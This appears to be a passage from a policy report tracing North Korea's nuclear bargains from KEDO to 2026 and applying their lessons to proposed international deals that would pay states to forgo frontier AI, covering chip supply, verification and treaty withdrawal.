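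KEDO withdrew its last workers on 8 January 2006 and ended the project on 31 May, blaming North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to do what the supply agreement required. The reactors were 34.5 per cent complete, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. South Korea agreed to pay for winding up the project, and in return its electricity company, KEPCO, got the reactor parts stored outside North Korea.

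Kerr's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project* reported that KEDO also demanded that North Korea pay for its losses, without naming a sum. North Korea said it was owed compensation instead, because the United States had broken the agreement. A State Department official thought North Korea would "probably not" return or pay for the vehicles and equipment KEDO had left behind. As of August 2026, KEDO still existed on paper to settle its remaining debts and legal obligations.

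## Later offers and the question of regime security, 2003–2026

One explanation for the failure of both bargains is that North Korea's leaders feared an American air strike, a South Korean takeover or an uprising at home more than they wanted energy. If KEDO had finished both reactors on time, the country would have had far more electricity but no more protection from these threats. If this explanation is right, faster construction might have postponed the crisis of 2002, but reactors and oil could never have persuaded the leaders to give up the nuclear programme. Since 2003 North Korea has received several offers that had less to do with energy, and its responses help to test this explanation.

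### Survival, normal relations or the bomb itself

American intelligence agencies favour the regime-security explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), they think Kim Jong Un, who succeeded his father in 2011, views nuclear weapons as a "guarantor of regime security" and has "no intention" of renouncing them. The explanation also fits the threat North Korea made in September 1990, when it linked its NPT membership to its alliance with Moscow.

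Other specialists think North Korea would have traded the programme for normal relations with the United States. Lawrence lists several who attribute North Korea's weapons to a hostile environment, including Leon Sigal, Robert Carlin, Joel Wit and the American general Vincent Brooks. They can point to January 1996, when, according to NTI, North Korea proposed a peace agreement to replace the Korean War armistice, along with looser sanctions and American assistance. The State Department responded favourably, but the two countries never signed one.

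Jonathan Pollack and the former diplomat Evans Revere doubt that North Korea would disarm on any terms. The strongest version of this view is that North Korea always meant to keep a bomb. NTI describes a Russian foreign ministry report from January 1996 which concluded that North Korea would not give up its programme because nuclear weapons had become symbolically important. The report counted more than 70 tests of explosive triggers near Yongbyon between 1991 and 1994, a period that fell mostly after the denuclearisation declaration with the South.

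Lawrence thinks North Korea's behaviour can neither prove nor disprove these views. That is true of any single episode, but the views lead to different expectations. A government that wanted normal relations should have given up more as relations improved. One determined to keep a bomb should have offered only what it could replace or hide. A government worried about survival might have wanted a deal and still refused to disarm, because it could not rely on what it would get in return.

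### What an uncertain promise is worth

Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal would benefit both sides, but neither can make its future promises believable. Suppose a buyer offers a country 1 a year to disarm, starting now, and the country values next year's payment at 95 per cent of this year's. If the payments are certain to continue for ever, the offer is worth:

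1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20

Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the payments stop for good. The country must also allow for the 80 per cent chance that the deal survives each year, so the offer is worth:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) = 1 ÷ 0.24, or about 4.2

The offer has lost almost four-fifths of its value, even if the buyer sincerely intends to keep its promise. A 20 per cent risk each year that a deal will end is plausible. It gives the deal a 41 per cent chance of surviving a four-year presidential term and an average life of five years. The Agreed Framework lasted eight years, while the United States left its 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after less than three, a month before President Trump first met Kim.

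Whether 4.2 is enough depends on the value of what the country gives up. If its weapons provide security worth 0.5 a year, they are worth 10 in total, so it should accept the certain offer and reject the uncertain one. For the country to accept the uncertain offer, the buyer would have to pay about 2.4 a year or reduce the annual risk to about 5 per cent.

A freeze is different because the country can go back to its weapons if the payments stop. Call the value of a freeze V. The country gets 1 now. Next year there is an 80 per cent chance that it still has the deal and a 20 per cent chance that it returns to weapons worth 10:

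V = 1 + 0.95 × (0.8 × V + 0.2 × 10), so V is about 12.1

The same country would therefore accept a freeze but refuse to dismantle its weapons, even if the other side offered the same compensation and was just as unreliable. It should still accept the deal if rebuilding took five years, which would make the deal worth 10.3, but refuse if rebuilding took six, which would make it worth slightly less than 10.

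These numbers are invented, and they leave out the worst outcome, in which a government disarms and then falls, and so cannot rebuild anything. The buyer also takes a risk, because the seller may keep hidden weapons or a secret plant, so the buyer will usually want disarmament before it delivers everything it promised.

The United States gave North Korea some form of written security assurance in 1993, 1994, 2000, 2005 and 2018. Such promises are easy to make, and nobody can enforce them against a superpower. No American promise could protect the Kims from their own people either. Trade and investment might have strengthened the economy, but they would also have exposed North Koreans to the much richer South.

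### Iraq and Libya

North Korean officials have often explained their position by pointing to governments that disarmed and were then attacked. In April 2003, during the American invasion of Iraq, the foreign ministry said that disarming through inspections "does not help avert a war but rather sparks it", and that only a powerful military deterrent could protect a country.

Libya was a closer comparison for North Korea's leaders. It had also bought centrifuges from the Khan network, and in December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up its nuclear programme. The United States restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In March 2011 American and European aircraft began attacking Gaddafi's forces during an uprising. Soon afterwards, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Washington had used promises of security and better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. Rebels killed Gaddafi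 that October.

Gaddafi's case counts against the view that normal relations would have been enough, since he received them and was still overthrown. It also shows why a government that fears its own people might want a bomb. Nuclear weapons are of little use against a crowd, but they might discourage foreigners from helping the rebels.

The comparison came up again in 2018, when Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, recommended the Libyan disarmament as a model for North Korea. Vice foreign minister Kim Gye-gwan objected that Libya had only been at an early stage of nuclear development. Trump said he was not following that model, but that what had happened to Gaddafi would most likely happen if there was no deal. The second remark weakened the reassurance, because the North Korean government already feared that outcome.

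These public statements may be propaganda, and they cannot explain how the programme began. North Korea was already seeking centrifuges in the 1990s, and Libya was still years from a bomb when it disarmed. But the statements have been consistent for more than twenty years, and they describe a real problem with American promises.

### Four offers after the Agreed Framework

The main later bargains differed in size as well as subject. The last column gives the immediate cause of failure.

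| Year | What North Korea would do | What it would receive | Where the deal failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Abandon all nuclear weapons and programmes; return to the NPT | A statement that the US would not attack; steps towards normal relations; energy aid; discussion of a light-water reactor | Order of disarmament and reactor; frozen bank accounts |
| 2007 | Shut down and disable Yongbyon's plants; declare its programmes | Up to 1 million tons of oil or equivalent aid; removal from the US terrorism list | Verification of the declaration |
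| 2012 | Stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon; readmit inspectors | 240,000 tons of food | Satellite launch |
| 2019 | Dismantle Yongbyon's plutonium and uranium plants | An end to the main economic sanctions, which the US refused | Weapons and plants outside Yongbyon |

### The reactor clause of September 2005

The 2005 statement came out of the six-party talks, which brought together the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia from August 2003. In it, the governments agreed to discuss supplying North Korea with a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". The American delegate, Christopher Hill, said this meant after North Korea had disarmed, passed verification and rejoined the NPT. The next day North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States should not even dream of disarmament before it had supplied the reactor. The two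 governments had had the same argument in 1993 about which step should come first.

Electricity alone does not explain why North Korea insisted on a reactor. South Korea had offered in July to send it 2,000 megawatts across the border, as much as KEDO's two reactors would have produced. But the South could have switched off that supply at any time. Bullychev attributed the North's demand to *juche*, its doctrine of self-reliance. He also considered whether the North was stalling while it built more weapons, or had no intention of disarming.

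On 21 September Russia's atomic energy chief, Alexander Rumyantsev, said his country was ready to build a plant. Bullychev proposed putting it on the Russian side of the border, with North Korean owners and Russian technicians. That would have avoided the North's weak grid and made it much easier to look after the used fuel. It would also have been a good test of North Korea's motives, because it offered electricity and some prestige but not control of a reactor. But a government that wanted independence had little reason to put its power station in another country.

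Four days before the statement, the US Treasury had accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering North Korean money, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. North Korea refused to continue the talks until it got the money back, and on 9 October 2006 it exploded a nuclear device with a yield of less than a kiloton.

The 2005 statement is only weak evidence that North Korea wanted normal relations, because its promise to disarm had no timetable. The 2006 nuclear test is stronger evidence that North Korea valued having a bomb. The test does not show that the country had stopped bargaining, since it agreed within weeks to return to the talks.

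### Oil for disablement, 2007–09

The agreement of February 2007 was closer to the Agreed Framework. It offered North Korea one million tons of oil, only two years' worth of the old KEDO deliveries. North Korea would receive 50,000 tons for shutting down its plutonium plants and the rest for disabling them and declaring its nuclear programmes. North Korea also got back its money that had been frozen in Macau.

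North Korea closed the 5-megawatt reactor in July 2007 and let IAEA inspectors return. Its workers removed equipment under American supervision, and in June 2008 they blew up the reactor's cooling tower on television. American officials estimated that most of this would take about a year to reverse. The United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism that October.

North Korea had by then submitted a declaration that covered its plutonium but did not properly account for enrichment or its nuclear work abroad. In September 2007, Israel had bombed a reactor in Syria that the United States said North Korea had helped to build. American negotiators wanted inspectors to take samples and visit undeclared sites. North Korea would not agree to this in writing, and objected that Washington was bringing forward demands from a later stage.

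North Korea had received about three-quarters of the promised aid when the talks broke down in December 2008. It expelled the inspectors after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch in April 2009, and tested a second nuclear device in May.

This episode counts against the idea that better relations would steadily lead to disarmament. North Korea got some of the political concessions it had long wanted and still concealed much of its programme. Its behaviour fits both of the other views. A government determined to keep its weapons would have traded away an old reactor and hidden its centrifuges, but one that merely distrusted Washington would also have preferred steps it could reverse within a year.

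### Food and a rocket, 2012

On 29 February 2012, about two months after Kim Jong Un took power, the United States and North Korea announced a new arrangement in separate statements. Diplomats called it the Leap Day deal. It included no reactor or oil, though North Korea said that light-water reactors would be a priority if the six-party talks resumed.

In March, North Korea announced that it would launch a satellite to mark the hundredth anniversary of Kim Il Sung's birth. It argued that a satellite was not a missile. American negotiators said they had warned that any such launch would end the deal, because satellite rockets and missiles use much the same technology. The launch failed on 13 April, and Washington cancelled the food aid. North Korea tested a third nuclear device in February 2013.

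North Korea gave up very little by breaking this agreement, so the breach is weak evidence of what it would have accepted in a larger deal. But Kim put a rocket launch and a family anniversary ahead of food aid and talks with Washington. This supports the view that weapons and prestige came first, unless he had inherited the launch and felt too insecure to cancel it.

### Hanoi, 2019

In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could reach the continental United States and a much more powerful nuclear device. The next year it stopped testing, and Kim met Trump in Singapore. Trump promised security guarantees, and Kim promised to work towards "complete denuclearization". According to Lawrence, North Korea suggested it would give up its weapons as part of a new peace settlement, but wanted the United States to take "corresponding measures" at the same time.

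When Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the plants at Yongbyon that made plutonium and enriched uranium. His foreign minister, Ri Yong-ho, said Kim wanted the UN to lift the civilian parts of five sanctions resolutions from 2016 and 2017 in return. Trump said this amounted to lifting the sanctions entirely. He also wanted other sites included. Reuters later reported that he had handed Kim a paper calling for North Korea to transfer its nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States. The two leaders left without an agreement.

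Kim's request for money rather than security looks like a problem for the regime-security explanation. Ri said security mattered more to North Korea, but it had asked for sanctions relief because it thought military concessions would be harder for Washington. This may have been an excuse. Kim may also have already felt safe from attack and now needed economic growth to stay in power.

The offer fits the commitment problem well. Kim would have kept his existing weapons and at least one enrichment site, so he could have gone on making uranium if the United States broke its word. Trump's demand would have taken away both, and they would have been hard to get back. But Washington had a similar problem, because lifting the UN sanctions would also have been hard to reverse. Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore them.

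Lawrence suggested trading Yongbyon for sanctions waivers that would allow investment in North Korean infrastructure. The proposal extended Lawrence's account of reactors as a way of committing both sides. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, already wanted to connect his country's railways and energy networks with the North's. The waivers would have given Kim less relief than he wanted, and his answer would have shown whether he valued lasting economic ties, but the United States never made such an offer.

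### Hecker's missed turning points

Siegfried Hecker, who visited North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010, argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that Washington repeatedly made the problem worse by walking away from imperfect deals. His examples include the end of the Agreed Framework in 2002, the aftermath of the 2005 statement, the failed rocket launch of 2012 and the Hanoi summit. In his view, North Korea pursued diplomacy and weapons at the same time, shifting its emphasis between them, while American officials concentrated on punishing violations and did not consider what North Korea could build once a deal ended.

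This argument's strength is that it does not depend on knowing what the Kims wanted. In 2012 inspectors would have returned to an enrichment plant that foreigners had seen only once. In 2019 the United States could have closed North Korea's only known source of plutonium, along with the reactors that can make tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases a bomb's power. Either step would have been useful even if North Korea never intended to disarm.

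Hecker is less convincing about how long these deals would have lasted. North Korea chose to launch the rocket in 2012, after what the Americans say were clear warnings. If it was always pursuing weapons alongside diplomacy, it would probably have used money from sanctions relief to expand its hidden plants while Yongbyon was closed. His case is strongest for 2002, when there was still a working freeze to save.

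Together, the offers favour a version of the regime-security explanation that changes over time. North Korea repeatedly accepted reversible limits and avoided irreversible ones. In the 1990s it had no tested weapon and little money, so normal relations might have been enough to persuade it to give up the programme, though nobody tested this by providing them. From 2006 it had much more to give up. It is hard to find evidence that by 2019 Kim was prepared to part with his whole arsenal for anything Washington might have offered.

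### The programme in December 2026

SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimates that North Korea has about 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 30 more, according to DW. The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024) estimated about 50 assembled warheads and enough material for up to 90 in total. The estimate of assembled warheads has grown by about five a year, while the estimate of material has hardly changed. Both estimates are uncertain because there are no inspectors in the country.

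The stock of material will probably grow faster now. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that an annex at Kangson, built in 2024, appears to have started operating in January. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that builders began another extension to the original enrichment plant at Yongbyon in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment plants every day. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) names three suspected sites, including one at Kusong.

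A rough calculation gives an idea of what the second plant at Yongbyon could add. The plant Hecker saw in 2010, which could make about 41 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, had six cascades. The new building has room for 28 cascades. If they are the same size and perform equally well, it could make:

41 × 28 ÷ 6, or about 190 kilograms a year

That would be enough for about seven simple implosion bombs at 25 kilograms each, the IAEA's usual yardstick, or about twelve of a more advanced design that needs roughly 15 kilograms. (Garwin's figure of 60 kilograms was for a cruder bomb.) The real figure could be quite different, since North Korea may have changed its centrifuges or the size of its cascades, and may not have filled the building.

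North Korea has also built the kind of reactor it spent decades asking others for. In 2010 it told Hecker that its small light-water reactor would be ready by 2012, but the IAEA did not see clear signs of operation until late 2023. After that delay, the Soviet timetable of 1985, for a much larger plant, looks less pessimistic. The reactor's latest period of operation began in April 2026, but it had run before then, since a statement by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) referred to its "continued operation" in March. North Korea can enrich the fuel itself, so no foreign supplier can stop the reactor by withholding fuel.

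During a visit to Seoul in April, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that activity at the older 5-megawatt reactor had increased rapidly and that work at the reprocessing plant had also increased (Euronews, 2026). The latest project is a large new building beside the main reactor. *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) links the building to Kim's call for more nuclear material, but its purpose is not yet clear.

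North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since 2017. It blew up the entrances to two test tunnels in 2018 and began restoring tunnels in 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*, American defence intelligence thinks North Korea could now carry out a seventh test whenever it chooses.

### Nuclear laws and the leader's survival

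A September 2022 law allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it believes an attack on its leadership or nuclear forces is imminent. It also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy endangers the command system. When parliament passed the law, Kim said there would be no more bargaining over denuclearisation.

The constitution that North Korea revised in March 2026 gives Kim personal command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate a launch to a separate nuclear command. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), this probably puts existing plans into law, because the 2022 act already covered delegation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) suggests that North Korea may be trying to deter a strike intended to kill its leaders.

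These rules are good evidence that protecting the leadership is now a central purpose of the arsenal. They are weaker evidence about the 1980s and 1990s, since any government that acquires nuclear weapons has to decide who can fire them. DW reports that the revised constitution also treats South Korea as a separate country on the southern border. Kim had already abandoned the goal of peaceful unification in 2024, and he has campaigned to keep South Korean culture away from his people. Both policies suggest that he still fears the South's appeal to them.

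### Russia returns

In June 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a treaty that commits each to help the other if it is attacked. North Korea has sent thousands of soldiers and large amounts of military equipment for the war in Ukraine, possibly in exchange for aid and military technology, according to Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026). Russia also weakened the sanctions in March 2024 by vetoing the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them.

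It is uncertain whether Russia is helping with the nuclear programme itself. *Strategic Costs and Russia’s Shifting Calculus on Nuclear Assistance to North Korea* (2026) argues that Moscow has lost its old reasons for holding back. North Korea already has a basic deterrent, so further help would reduce Russia's remaining influence only slightly, and a stronger North Korea makes more trouble for Washington. This explains why Russia might help, but it is not evidence that Russia has done so.

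In 1990 North Korea argued that it would need a bomb if it lost Moscow's protection. It now has a Russian defence treaty again, yet it is building weapons faster than before. Kim may distrust the new alliance because of how the last one ended, or he may want both the treaty and the weapons.

### The offer Kim ignored

In a speech in March 2026, Kim said North Korea would not exchange disarmament for economic benefits or security guarantees. Shim reports in *North Korea's nuclear status is irreversible* that Kim credited nuclear weapons with deterring war and leaving more resources for the economy. Kim spoke a few weeks after the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader. North Korean state media say the country's "nuclear shield and sword" has protected it from a similar operation, according to Gulf Times' *Why North Korea's nuclear arsenal is a growing worry*.

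Kim has not ruled out talks, but he wants Washington to drop its "hostile policy" and respect North Korea's status as a nuclear state. In September, the United States, South Korea and Japan again called for denuclearisation. The foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, replied that her country was "unchanged in its will to keep nuclear weapons forever" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea slams ‘unrealistic’ calls for denuclearization by US, ROK, Japan*).

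Trump said he was eager to meet Kim when he visited China for a summit in November, but North Korea did not publicly respond. Days later, Kim toured two factories for nuclear material, one new and one still expanding, and called for more weapons. Moon Seong Mook, a South Korean analyst quoted in Newsday's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026), thought Kim was telling Trump not to raise denuclearisation if he wanted a meeting.

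Analysts often say that Kim wants recognition as a nuclear power so that he can demand an end to sanctions. Zwirko (2026) reports in *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone* that Kim denied this during his tour of nuclear facilities, though a negotiator would deny it whether or not it was true. Panda (2026), in *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*, thinks Kim may have been signalling what kind of arms control he would discuss. Such talks would presumably aim to limit the arsenal, and Washington would get much less in return for its concessions than it sought in 1994.

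## What the case implies for paying states to forgo frontier AI

Some researchers want to offer states a similar deal for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. States would accept limits on what they develop in return for chips, money or access to AI systems. The researchers fear that future systems could help people make biological weapons or could escape human control.

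Much AI governance research looks to nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such studies. Two recent treaty proposals also cite North Korea, chiefly as a warning about states that leave treaties. Neither proposal makes the comparisons below with KEDO, the fuel oil and the uranium programme, and the drafters might reject some of them.

### What states would receive, and for what

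*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists benefits that the leading AI states and companies could offer: resources such as computing power, data and training methods; access to finished AI systems; and money from company profits or taxes. Most recipients would be low- and middle-income countries. The leading states could make any of these benefits conditional on compliance with safety rules, so the restriction and the way of checking it would depend on the deal.

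*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. Members would sell large quantities of advanced AI chips only to states that regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard. An International AI Agency would monitor compliance, at first by checking documents and test results and perhaps later by inspecting data centres. Approved states could still train frontier models, but they would give up secrecy and some freedom of action.

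*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more demanding treaty, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs using more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs above 10^22 would need approval. Members could still buy and use AI chips, but inspectors would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Exporters would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of anyone working towards superintelligence, so a state that joined would also gain some safety from attack.

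*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It focuses mainly on countries outside the rich world. A companion post, *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), suggests shared multilingual models, patent pools, credits for computing time on Indian supercomputers, responsible licensing, and a review of harms once systems are in use. None of these measures requires a country to forgo frontier AI.

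Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager have modelled a different exchange, in which the leader in a dangerous technology shares knowledge with a rival that agrees to hold back. The leader would need a way to check that the rival had kept the agreement, and could not take the knowledge back if it had not. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would also be more closely matched than before. That is a risk because, in a related model by Stafford and others that Hatz describes, races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

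Other schemes mix these elements. *Chips for Peace*, by Cullen O'Keefe, would have a coalition regulate frontier AI at home, deny key inputs to outsiders and share benefits with members. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, the benefits are meant to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also describes trade as an inducement. Under one plan, certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

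Of all these, only the draft treaty clearly calls for states to forgo frontier AI altogether, including the United States and China. In 1994, by contrast, the United States kept its own nuclear weapons. Including both countries may make the bargain easier for others to accept. One study in Hatz's review attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, to Soviet suspicion that it would lock in American dominance.

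### Will the payer still pay in ten years?

North Korea's suppliers failed in different ways. The Soviet Union ran out of money and then dissolved, while KEDO depended on parliaments that had never voted for the deal and could attach new conditions every year.

Supplying chips avoids part of this problem because the recipient buys them, so no legislature has to provide $4.6 billion. The sellers also have a commercial reason to want the arrangement to continue. The draft treaty's inspectorate would have more secure funding than KEDO, whose members gave whatever they thought appropriate. The United States and China would pay assessed contributions, though either could block the budget.

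The exporting governments' willingness to sell has to last. Belfield expects American chip controls to survive because both parties support them, but support for withholding chips does not guarantee that a later administration will still let a government that has accepted inspections buy them. Even a modest yearly risk of cancellation would remove much of the offer's value, as it did for North Korea.

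The offer also loses value if the recipient learns to make its own chips. Belfield thought in 2024 that this was years if not decades away, while Scher and colleagues note that China already makes some notable AI chips. A state that was learning to make them would have less reason each year to keep the bargain, even if the sellers met all their obligations.

Money could be more durable, depending on its form. A yearly grant from AI taxes would be as exposed to politics as the oil was. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, the online summary of Dennis and colleagues' work, mentions a bond that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally. Once the shares were bought, recipients would no longer depend on a yearly vote, though they would depend on the companies' profits.

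### Does payment come before or after verification?

The Agreed Framework let North Korea put off inspections of its past plutonium production until the reactors were well advanced. Belfield's agreement reverses this order, with approval first and chips afterwards. This is easier with chips than with reactors because a state needs new chips every few years. Regular chip purchases resemble the Framework's oil deliveries, in which neither side had to trust the other with much at once.

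Approval achieves little, however, unless inspectors know what the state had at the start. North Korea's 1992 declaration was wrong, and nobody could tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Scher and colleagues see a similar problem with chips. They insist on finding existing chips because the danger depends on the number that are unmonitored, not their share of the total. They would compare sales records with electricity use, whistleblowers' reports and intelligence, and start collecting this information before the treaty took effect.

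The draft's rules for short-notice inspections are weaker than they first appear. A state would have 24 hours to open a suspected site, but the United States and China would both have to approve the inspection, so each could veto an inspection of itself. The two Koreas' 1991 denuclearisation declaration had the same flaw, and they never carried out an inspection under it. The draft partly makes up for this by letting the two powers rely on their own intelligence services.

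Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's demand for a special inspection in North Korea as a precedent for acting on intelligence from member states. The demand did set that precedent, but North Korea refused the inspection and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. In 1993 the Security Council only invited North Korea to comply. The draft by Scher and colleagues specifies what could follow a refusal, including sanctions and, eventually, force.

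### Can the payment serve the forbidden purpose?

Critics of the 1994 deal pointed out that light-water reactors also make plutonium. Those reactors would at least have made it harder to build a bomb. The objection is stronger against a deal that supplies AI chips, because the same chip can train a new model or run an existing one.

A rough calculation shows how little warning there might be. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. If a data centre with 10,000 of them ran at half that speed, it would reach the draft treaty's limit in:

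10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds) = about 2.3 days

It would take about seven weeks to match the computing power that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In 1994 North Korea would have needed at least three and a half months to extract the plutonium from its used fuel, and then more time to build a bomb.

Scher and colleagues would connect the chips with slow cables, which would hinder training but allow ordinary use. With the methods of 2025, chips that are training a model together have to exchange data much faster than chips that are running a finished one. Inspectors would also stay on site, and if they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. These measures are more intrusive than anything North Korea accepted at its frozen plants, but they would need to be, given the short warning time.

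Chip factories are more dangerous to hand over than chips because they can supply a programme for many years. The draft treaty would presume approval for chip sales between members but not for sales of chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues worry particularly about a state that joins, builds a chip industry and then leaves.

Access to a finished model is a safer payment, because the recipient gets neither the chips nor the model. The recipient can spend money on almost anything, including chips if somebody will sell them. Technical knowledge is the payment closest to the capability the recipient is supposed to forgo, unless the leader shares only what helps with safety.

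### Does the text cover a second route?

The freeze at Yongbyon covered plutonium, but North Korea also pursued uranium enrichment, which the Agreed Framework prohibited only by referring to another document. The obvious second route to frontier AI is a training method that needs less computing power.

Belfield acknowledges that his agreement would encourage states to look for such methods, smuggle chips and develop their own. He thinks existing export controls already create these incentives, and he judged that smuggling was fairly limited. He also accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread over many small sites reduced the need for large data centres.

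The draft treaty would address this route by restricting research into more efficient training, training spread across sites, better AI chips and different approaches to AI that might lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. They add that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

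The limit on unmonitored clusters shows why this matters. Sixteen H100s at half speed would need four years to perform 10^24 operations, which is slow enough to be fairly safe. If training became three times more efficient each year, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in:

- 16 months, using the methods available after one year;
- about 5 months, after two years;
- less than 2 months, after three years.

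Regulators could keep lowering the limits, and Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to review them every year or every couple of months. The draft treaty lets its director-general change a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs American and Chinese approval. But if efficiency kept improving, the limits would eventually be low enough to cover home computers, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict the research itself.

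Such a ban is much easier to write than to enforce. They suggest interviewing researchers, tracking their employment, placing auditors in some organisations and offering whistleblowers asylum. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to track. They concede that a different approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Such a project would be harder to find than a hall of centrifuges, and foreign governments took years to work out how far North Korea's centrifuge work had got.

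It therefore matters what members do when they suspect a breach but cannot prove it. In 2002 the United States cut off the oil about six weeks after making its accusation, and lost a freeze that was still working. Under the draft treaty, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The council could then order more monitoring before anyone turned to sanctions. North Korea might still have answered evasively, but the two sides would have had something to try before ending the deal.

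### What happens on exit?

AI researchers draw more directly on North Korea's departure from the NPT than on any other part of its history, and they take different lessons from it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty between NATO's members and China that caps the computing power used in training. He would let a member leave at four months' notice because of "extraordinary events", the NPT's phrase.

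Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be able to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre, which would use roughly the output of one of KEDO's reactors, is 12 months, but one company has completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose four. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other scholars examined.

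Finke cites North Korea to show that members may disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate. (He gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three.) He would omit the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, though by his own account that treaty let members leave after about 14 years. Even without an exit clause, a state might be able to leave, because international law sometimes excuses states from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the rise of an outside competitor could qualify.

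His notice period is meant to protect the state that leaves. The ones who needed protection when North Korea left the NPT were the remaining members, because it kept its reactor, used fuel and expertise. Four months' notice would do little about a state that already had a data centre. At the speed calculated above, that state could pass the draft treaty's training limit within days of its release.

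Scher and colleagues concentrate on this danger. They would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. This rule goes further than any precedent they found. They point out that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The rule might work better for chips than it would have for North Korea's largely home-built plants, because most countries import their AI chips. But a government that has decided to break out is unlikely to give up its data centres first, so the rule would mainly help the others justify acting against it. Scher and colleagues therefore also mention physical controls, such as switches that let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries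 renew their licences.

### Which payments are easiest to cut off

Such controls would make chips easier to withdraw, which helps the seller and hurts the buyer. The main forms of payment differ considerably in how easily they can be withdrawn.

| Payment | How quickly the payer can stop it | What the recipient keeps | Whom this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | New sales at once; chips already delivered keep working | Working chips that fall behind within a few years | Recipient, for a while |
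| Chips that need a foreign licence to run | When the licence expires, or sooner | Useless hardware | Payer |
| Remote access to computing power | Almost immediately | Work already completed | Payer |
| Yearly share of revenue | Before the next payment | Earlier payments | Payer, but less strongly |
| Shares in AI companies | Only by freezing or seizing them | An asset that pays dividends | Recipient |

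The Korean record suggests that governments withdrawing benefits start with the one they can stop most quickly. KEDO suspended the oil within weeks of the uranium accusation but kept building the reactors for another year. Money already paid is not completely safe either, as North Korea found when the authorities in Macau froze its bank accounts.

Export controls show how this could work with AI. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips, mainly to limit China's access to them, and several US allies later joined in. Belfield notes that the controls affect the whole world market, so a buyer can lose its supply because of a decision it had no part in.

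Governments could restrict remote access in the same way. Scher and colleagues suggest that members of their proposed treaty could, if necessary, stop outsiders from renting chips in member states or using AI models online. A country that had accepted rented computing power in return for restraint could lose it through a similar decision, but it would keep any model it had already downloaded.

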